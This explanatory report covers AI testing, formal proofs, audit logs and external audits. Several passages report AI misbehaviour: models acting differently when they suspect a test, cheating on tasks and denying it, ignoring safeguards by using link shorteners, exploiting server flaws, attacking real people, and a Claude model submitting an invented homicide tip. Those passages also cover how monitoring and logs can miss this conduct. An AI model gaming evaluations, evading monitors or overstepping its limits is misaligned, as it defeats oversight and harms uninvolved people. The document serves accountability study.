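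Monitoring and rollback worked better. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours. This limited the damage, but millions of people had probably already used the faulty version.

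OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update. These are sensible responses to the faults it found, but OpenAI published its account a week after the release, too early to show whether they work. It also accepts that its tests won't catch everything.

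### When the model recognises the test

Large language models can often recognise when someone is testing them, an ability that the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation awareness. A loan-scoring model has no way to tell a test application from a real one, so it treats both the same.

This undermines the rule of three, and more tests can't fix the problem. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean results put an upper bound on its failure rate under suspicion, but they are weak evidence of its failure rate with real users.

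The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, has found signs of the problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

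In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so these figures don't show how misleading the results are. Anthropic has looked for a closer link between suspicion and behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one audit, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it improved or worsened.

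*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

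If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five. But peralice used one task, did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative". The true gap could also be larger, because the model may have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line. Developers could run the same comparison across their own safety tests and publish both rates.

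Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

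A pass is therefore now less informative than a failure, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A failure still shows that the model can act badly, even if it recognised the test.

Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. In separate research, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

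Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by giving an agent tools that return believable data. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to search for misbehaviour. These methods observe the model as it works rather than in a test, though a model may detect monitoring too. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which had contributions from more than 100 experts, as finding that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct".

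### What a proof covers

For some parts of a system, engineers can now replace a sample of tests with a proof that covers every case. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, and a computer can check each step of the proof. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

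The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. However long a fuzz test runs, it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs and apply to every input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

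The rule of three doesn't apply here, because a proof covers every input within its scope. But these proofs cover only particular entry points to each library, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They show that a library won't fail in the specified ways, not that it gives the right answer. The verification researcher Bhargavan (2026) argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that anyone who publishes verified code should state exactly what they proved, what they assumed and where the limits are.

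In an AI system, proofs of this kind suit the ordinary code around the model. A lender could use them for the software that reads uploaded payslips, controls access to applicants' records or writes the log. They are especially useful where AI has written the code and few people have read it, since the proof checker works without anyone reading the code. Somebody still has to check that the specification describes the right behaviour.

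Proofs about the model itself are possible but more limited. Owotogbe and colleagues note that formal methods can establish whether a stated condition holds for all inputs within a defined range. A lender might prove, for example, that raising an applicant's income never lowers their score if everything else stays the same. The lender could not prove that its refusals are correct, because that depends on whether people would have repaid loans they never received. OpenAI would have had similar difficulty proving that a model was not sycophantic, because nobody has specified precisely when an answer agrees with a user too much.

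## What must a log contain to settle what happened?

Tests and proofs deal with what a system would do under stated conditions. After a complaint, someone has to establish from the records what it did on one occasion. Engineers usually decide what to record long before anyone knows what the complaint will be about.

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), Joshua Kroll argued in 2021 that traceability must connect how people build and run a system to the governance purposes its records serve. An engineer who follows this advice starts with the questions a forum may ask, then works out which records are needed to answer them. A team that records whatever is easiest to capture can produce an enormous log and still be unable to answer the main question.

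An investigation usually needs both the records a system produces, which show how it ran, and records about the system, such as test reports, risk assessments and staff manuals. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction.

### Five conditions for a usable log

Nian and colleagues use the example of an agent that emailed something it shouldn't have. They derive a requirement for the log from each thing an auditor must establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is reliable.

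| Condition | Question it answers | What the email agent's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The recipient and content of each email, and each database query with its result |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | Blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents |
| Rules that an auditor can check | Did the agent comply? | Every fact the rules depend on, such as who approved an email and when |
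| Responsibility that an auditor can assign | Who was responsible? | The chain from the employee who set the task to the tool that carried it out |
| Protection against silent changes | Is the evidence reliable? | A way to detect later edits |

A log can include every action and still be of little use because it leaves out details an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor needs five details about each database query: the time, the tool, the query itself, the result and who asked for it. A log that lists every query but gives only the time and the tool covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the details. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage of actions separately from coverage of details.

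The circumstances of an action can change how an auditor should interpret it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent queries a database and writes an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the query and the final email, the task looks routine, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found wording that got past the check.

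A log that lacks one phase in ten may be missing a single step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues count the missing steps (or time) as well as the missing phases. They have not found a way to tell a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Software could help by marking the start and end of every phase.

To assign responsibility, an auditor has to trace each action back to the person who started the task. The measure is the share of actions for which the log preserves the entire chain from that person to the action. When several agents jointly produce a result, the chain becomes a network, which is harder to reconstruct.

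Nian and colleagues argue that a sound audit needs all five conditions, but they have no formal proof that the five are enough. They also consider only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Other rules, such as a ban on disclosing anything that might identify a customer, take judgement to apply even when the log is good.

### The missing approval

Suppose a company lets its agent email customer data only after a manager has approved the email. The agent sends a customer's account history to an outside address, and the customer complains. The log contains the full email, the recipient, the time, the agent's name and the data it used, but has no field for approval. The log would be the same whether or not a manager had approved the email.

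| | If the manager approved | If nobody approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | The agent drafts the email | The agent drafts the email |
| 10:03 | The manager approves it | Nothing happens |
| 10:05 | The agent sends it | The agent sends it |
| What the log shows | A draft at 10:01 and an email at 10:05 | A draft at 10:01 and an email at 10:05 |
| Did the agent follow the rule? | Yes | No |

The rule required approval, but the log is the same whether or not the manager gave it. An auditor who has only the log therefore cannot determine whether the rule was broken.

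Recording more events helps only if some of them depend on the approval. The company could add a million entries on server load, response times and other emails, and the two histories would still look the same in the log.

Nian and colleagues prove the general case, that if a fact needed to check a rule is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the log can't settle whether the agent complied. They call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a rule that a log can settle. But it gives engineers a quick check before release. They can write down each rule, list the facts needed to check it and compare the list with the fields in the log. If five of a company's 20 rules require approval, engineers can't check those five from a log without an approval field.

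Other evidence may supply the missing information. The manager may have approved the email in a chat message, or may remember approving it, although a manager who faces blame has a reason to remember it that way.

The log needs more than a box marked "approved". If the box is empty, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the email or the software failed to record the approval, so a lack of approval should be recorded explicitly. The log also needs the approver's name and the time, because an approval at 10:30 would have come too late. It must also identify the exact text the manager approved, in case the agent changed the email afterwards.

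### Records that nobody can quietly change

Even a log with the right fields is poor evidence if someone can edit it before an audit. Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not mathematically linked. Level 2 links each entry to the next with a "hash chain".

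A hash is a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, copies the first hash into it, and calculates a hash of the whole.
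3. It repeats this for every new entry, so each hash depends on everything that came before.
4. An auditor recalculates the hashes in order and compares them with the stored ones.

If somebody changes entry 40 from "not approved" to "approved", its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. They can update that copy, but this changes entry 41's hash, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 42. Someone who controls the whole log could update every later entry in the same way and leave a chain that looks intact.

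Level 3 makes this harder with digital signatures. The software uses a secret key to sign the hashes, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An employee who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret key can't sign the altered version.

Signatures do not stop a company that holds its own key from rewriting its log. One remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, every night. If the company later changes an old entry, its new chain won't lead to the hash the regulator has. The regulator can also use that hash to detect whether the company has deleted entries from the end of the log, which the remaining chain would not reveal.

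Signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signing. A hash or signature also can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the approval screen records "approved" whenever a manager closes the window, the hash chain will preserve that error.

If the approval entry contains the hash of the email text the manager saw, the auditor can also use it to check whether the agent rewrote the email before sending it.

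### What it costs and how rare it is

Checking and signing an agent's actions can add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from a layer of software between an agent and its tools. The software compares each action with the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool calls it checks. The median delay over 1,000 actions was 8.3 milliseconds, and only 1% of delays exceeded 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that performs 100 actions would therefore lose about one second in total, while a language model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

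Speed is therefore not a good reason to do without such records. The measurement doesn't cover storage or the time people spend reviewing held actions. The layer also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions by mistake, and each of these flags would cause a needless interruption.

The layer stopped all 48 attacks in the researchers' test. By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to about 6% would still be possible even if the attacks were independent, and the researchers chose the attacks themselves. The layer's records identify the agent that acted and its session, but not the full chain back to the person who set the task, so they only partly meet the condition on responsibility.

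The evidence that existing agents fall short is weaker. The scan of six open-source projects found security flaws, which don't show how good a project's logs are. The scanner also put only 134 of its 617 findings in its highest confidence group. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of the dismissed findings concerned powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its add-ons. Some of the 617 earlier findings might also be false alarms.

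*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) offers more direct evidence from the documentation of 47 platforms that teams use to release software or to run models and agents. None of the platforms recorded by default a hash covering everything that determines an AI system's behaviour: the model version, instructions, tools, data retrieval and settings.

Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 gave this combination a version number. A version number is less reliable than a hash because someone can attach it to the wrong thing. Azarang describes a system whose release label was wrong for 12 releases in a row, although every hash in the same record was correct. An auditor may therefore be able to prove that "version 12" sent an email but not what instructions version 12 had. The survey covers what the documentation describes, and a platform may record more.

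Investigators can recover a little information when the log is missing. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a separate test with all identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, which is far too low to assign blame. The method also can't show whether a manager approved anything.

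The researchers built all the tools in these experiments themselves and tested each one separately. They have not yet fully audited a deployed agent, so nobody knows how well the five conditions work together in practice.

### A death that recorded data helped to explain

Crash investigators have long worked with recorded data. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

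The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. Each time it did, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but its designers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Video from inside the car showed that the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down.

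A log of only speed and braking would have shown that the car failed to stop. The changing classifications helped to explain why and revealed faults that engineers could fix, such as the discarded positions.

Investigators could not tell from the car's data why Uber had accepted the one-second delay or how well it supervised its operators. They also needed records about the system and people to question. The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators. If investigators had relied on the car's data alone, they would have placed too much of the responsibility on the operator.

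### A false tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which, unlike after a fatal crash, nobody knew there was something to investigate. In October, the company disclosed that its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

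The form was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was a police page about the case. It didn't describe the killer, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report.

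The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records. It had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

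The log contained the model's exact words, so it was easy to establish what had happened once somebody looked. The five conditions don't guarantee that anyone will look. Nian and colleagues measure the delay in detecting a breach, but a system with a long delay can still count as auditable. Under their formal definition, the delay ends as soon as the log contains enough information to reveal the breach, even if nobody has read it. By that measure, the delay in Philadelphia could have been close to zero.

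Finding one bad action among millions of records is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

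Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity and published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip. The company considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed it.

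It is less clear whether the model broke a rule. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage Bot Mutiny quotes. Software could easily have enforced a ban on submitting forms. Deciding whether a tip is "destructive" takes judgement, although most people would see that an invented witness could send detectives after the wrong person.

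Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. A monitor that reads the log while the agent is working could stop the next action, whereas a search two months later can only help repair the damage. The company could also require a person's approval before some actions.

### When several companies hold the evidence

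A company can't log what happens inside another company's software. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Businesses that use an outside AI service often record its inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds and any later processing. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time a rejected applicant complains.

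A company can record much of the necessary information itself. A lender that writes the prompt, retrieves the documents and sets the threshold can log all three. It depends on its supplier for the model version and notice of any changes. It can ask for both in the contract, though a small lender may lack the bargaining power to get them.

Agents make the problem worse because they use many outside tools. Most agents now connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* compares to a USB-C port. The latest release lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems, but the protocol still has no standards for tracing and logging. A company might therefore be able to prove that an agent had permission to read its customer database, but not which employee's request led it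 to do so.

Companies can link different suppliers' records themselves by giving each task an identifier and passing it along with every request. This works only if every supplier keeps the identifier and is willing to share its log. Nian and colleagues list combining partial logs from several parties as an unsolved research problem.

### The people in the log

A detailed log can threaten privacy. To show what the email agent disclosed, the company has to keep a copy of the customer's data, and that copy could also leak. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call this a paradox of traceability. They report on a workshop of 30 experts, who gave the example of a medical agent whose errors must be traceable although its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

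Jenkins and colleagues suggest storing the trail in layers, limiting access to incident records by role, disclosing only the relevant parts, and deleting routine records sooner than those a regulator may need. These are proposals for research. For example, the email agent's main log could hold only a hash of each message, with the full text in a separate store that few people can open. An auditor could still use the hash to check that the text was genuine. Once the company deleted the text, however, no one could tell from the hash what the message had disclosed, so some loss of evidence seems unavoidable.

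Logs also record employees' work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about those systems, and 22% said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began. Some of the changes were ones a regulator would hope for, such as taking more care over documentation.

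But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A protected log of every edit would expose these changes, but it wouldn't stop employees from entering a flattering figure in the first place. A log may also become less accurate if staff expect managers to use it against them.

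Most respondents did not think record-keeping had done more harm than good. Of the 58 who said it had changed their organisation, 50 described the changes as positive. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less. Some were managers, who may see monitoring differently from the people they monitor.

The survey also suggests that these records mainly serve the organisations that keep them. It found that 74% of organisations kept them at least partly to monitor or improve performance, while only 11% of respondents reported outside questions or challenges about them. Companies that justify detailed monitoring as necessary for accountability should be able to name the outside body that will use the results.

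### Tracing an action is not justifying it

A perfect log could show that a manager approved the email at 10:03 and the agent sent it at 10:05, but not whether the customer's data should have gone to that address. The Uber data showed that the one-second delay worked as designed, and investigators still had to judge whether the design was acceptable.

Azarang distinguishes justifiability from provenance, which covers where something came from, and traceability, which covers how things relate. A decision to release an AI system is justifiable if the evidence available at the time was enough to permit it. A test of justifiability can end in a refusal, unlike a test of provenance or traceability.

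Azarang proposes four checks. The team must have released the same software it tested, including the model, instructions and other settings that affect behaviour. The test results must come from that version. The approval must cover that version and come from someone entitled to give it. The approval must also come after the evidence it relies on. If a manager approved a release at 11:00 and the test results arrived at 15:00, the approval can't have been based on those results.

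Software can perform all four checks on well-kept records and block a release that fails. The checks do not show whether the manager read the results or just clicked a button, as Azarang accepts. They also can't settle questions of value. A lender's records might show exactly who added the college default rate to a model, which tests the model passed and who approved it, but someone would still have to defend using that variable before a forum that could reject it.

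Public descriptions of agents cover logs much more often than they cover ways to check, stop or correct an agent. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents, chosen for their detail. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only six made clear when someone could step in, four described independent checks on the agent's work, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one described how people could challenge an action. Developers may have such arrangements without publishing them.

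Shi and DiFranzo stress that a log only provides evidence for an accountability procedure. If an agent emails customers' data to a stranger, the customers can't ask about it unless they know it happened. They need to be notified and given the name of the organisation responsible, a way to have the mistake corrected, and a reference number for the log entry.

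## Do audits change the systems they examine?

Most customers can't inspect a company's logs, so an auditor with access has to do it for them. An audit can find a fault, but the system improves only if the company fixes it. The best evidence that audits can lead to improvement comes from factories in India, where pollution fell after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. For AI, a follow-up study found large improvements in face-analysis products that outsiders had publicly criticised. There is no comparable evidence for the audits that New York City requires of hiring software, or for the assessors now working inside AI companies.

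### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. ("Artifacts" here are mostly documents.)

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
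| Scoping | Study what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part and how they made decisions | Stakeholder map, system map and interview report |
| Artifact collection | Gather the team's records and look for gaps | Checklist, datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and risk chart |
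| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes | Action plan, design history file and summary report |

The paper follows two imaginary clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen families for child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements and the principles it intends to follow. The auditors barely examine the system itself at this point. They first conduct an ethical review of who is likely to be affected and how. This review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors then rate how severe the harm could be in a social impact assessment. For example, a bad photo booth annoys or excludes some customers, while a bad screening tool could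 break up a family or leave a child in danger.

During mapping, the auditors interview the people who built the system. Each team may have made a sensible decision given what it knew, but the decisions may still work badly together. The auditors also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", an engineering method for listing the ways a system could fail and ranking them so that the worst get tested first. For the photo booth, the possible failures include the camera not recognising the expressions of people with autism and people from cultures where smiling for strangers is unusual.

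Next, the auditors check whether the team produced all the documents it should have. If some are missing, the auditors may write them or may be able to make the team do so. The documents can suggest what to test. About 78% of the people in the photo booth's training pictures are 45 or younger, according to the datasheet, so the auditors might check whether the camera works as well for older customers.

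In the testing stage, auditors pick inputs likely to cause trouble. For the screening tool, they try varied family profiles to see whether the model has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, based on how likely and severe it is.

Finally, auditors and engineers agree on what to fix. The photo booth's makers could retrain the model on more varied pictures, ask customers for permission and leave the smile trigger off by default. The screening tool might be too risky to build. A design history file collects all the documents so that someone can reconstruct the main decisions later, and the summary report condenses that file.

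Raji, Smart and colleagues leave the company to decide which systems need an audit and how close the error rates of two groups must be to pass. Auditors also judge a system against the company's own principles, so a company with undemanding principles will find it easier to do well. The paper explains how to run an audit, but both clients are invented, so it offers no evidence that an audit improves a system. It cites the success of internal audits at controlling risk in industries such as aviation and finance, but notes that regulators there also require other checks.

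### Who gets access, who pays and who can publish

Internal auditors work for the same company as the people they audit. Raji, Smart and colleagues accept that this makes objectivity difficult and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Alternatively, the company can hire outsiders, or outsiders can examine the system without the company's permission.

| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
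|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The company's own staff | An outside firm or non-profit | Researchers or journalists with no contract |
| Access | Potentially all records and staff, before release | Whatever the agreement allows | Usually only the finished product |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | Grants, donors or readers |
| Who decides what to publish | The company | Depends on the agreement | The auditor |

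Auditors with better access to a system usually have less freedom to publish what they find. An outsider who sends test applications to a lender might discover that it approves fewer Black applicants, but not that a manager ignored a warning about the disparity. An employee could find the warning but might not be allowed to tell anyone outside the company.

A regulator can avoid this trade-off if the law lets it demand records. The Massachusetts Attorney General obtained enough information from Earnest to describe its models' variables and its missing certificates, and published her allegations. Few regulators have the staff to do this for many companies, which is one reason lawmakers turn to private auditors.

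### The companies that an audit named

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an independent audit of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the products on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The paper named the companies behind them, IBM, Microsoft and Face++.

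In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test on newer versions of the same products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
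| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Across everyone photographed, the three named companies' error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In the follow-up, Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%.

All three companies named in the audit updated their products within seven months, and accuracy improved most for the group on which the audit had found the most errors, according to a summary of Raji and Buolamwini's study. The timing suggests that the audit contributed to these changes. The auditors had a good set of test pictures and were free to publish the companies' names, but they did not see any code or training data.

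However, the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Nobody chose at random which companies to name, and five companies are too few to average out the differences between them. The larger problem is that Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results. They did worse in 2018 than the named companies, but they may also have improved since 2017, perhaps by as much. To estimate the effect of being named, the researchers would have needed to test all five companies before the first audit and publish the results of only some.

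The named companies also knew which pictures to expect. Retesting with new photographs instead of the same ones would have shown whether the companies had improved their products for darker-skinned women generally or only for photographs like those in the audit.

Even a real improvement in accuracy may not reduce harm. A shop that uses face analysis to decide which customers to follow will not necessarily treat them better if the software classifies their gender more accurately. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the real-world effects of such audits remain hard to understand.

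### New York's compulsory audits

If Gender Shades worked, it did so by embarrassing a few large companies. New York City has tried to make audits routine. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must get an independent bias audit of such software every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

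The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the software recommends 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 240 of 1,000 female applicants. The rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

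Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 can comply with this law by publishing that figure, although it may be breaking other laws. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates, since software that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1.

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices from 13.

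The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer may have no audit on its website for at least three reasons:

- It doesn't use hiring software of this kind.
- It does, but has decided that the law doesn't apply because people make the decisions and the software's output doesn't outweigh everything else they consider.
- The law applies, and the employer has ignored it.

All three look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The city could solve much of the problem by requiring employers to publish a short statement of which software they use and why they think it is exempt.

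The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. This may be because most hiring software treats groups fairly similarly, or because employers with bad results tend not to publish them. Those employers have a reason to stop using the software or to decide that the law never applied to them.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. His office called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible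 breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

These were possible breaches, and a single company could account for more than one of them, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Still, the two public bodies reached very different conclusions about the same companies, which suggests that the law is hard to check from outside or that the department did not look very hard. The department struggled most when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants are also least likely to complain in those cases, because they don't know that software has screened them.

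The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting reports that the department has committed to most of them. Better enforcement should produce more published audits, but neither the Comptroller nor Wright and colleagues measured whether hiring became fairer. Researchers could study this at companies that hire both in New York and in cities without such a law. If the gap between groups' selection rates narrowed in New York but not in the other cities, the audits would be a plausible cause.

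### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but the employer or the software's supplier can still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who reports embarrassing results may not be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested how much this incentive matters.

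Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

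Hardly anyone believed the reports. A factory could reportedly buy one for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two heavily polluted regions that had to use private auditors. The researchers randomly put half of them under new rules with four parts:

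1. The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency visited without warning to repeat some of the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of being checked.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

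The other factories kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers had the same agency check a random sample of them too, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

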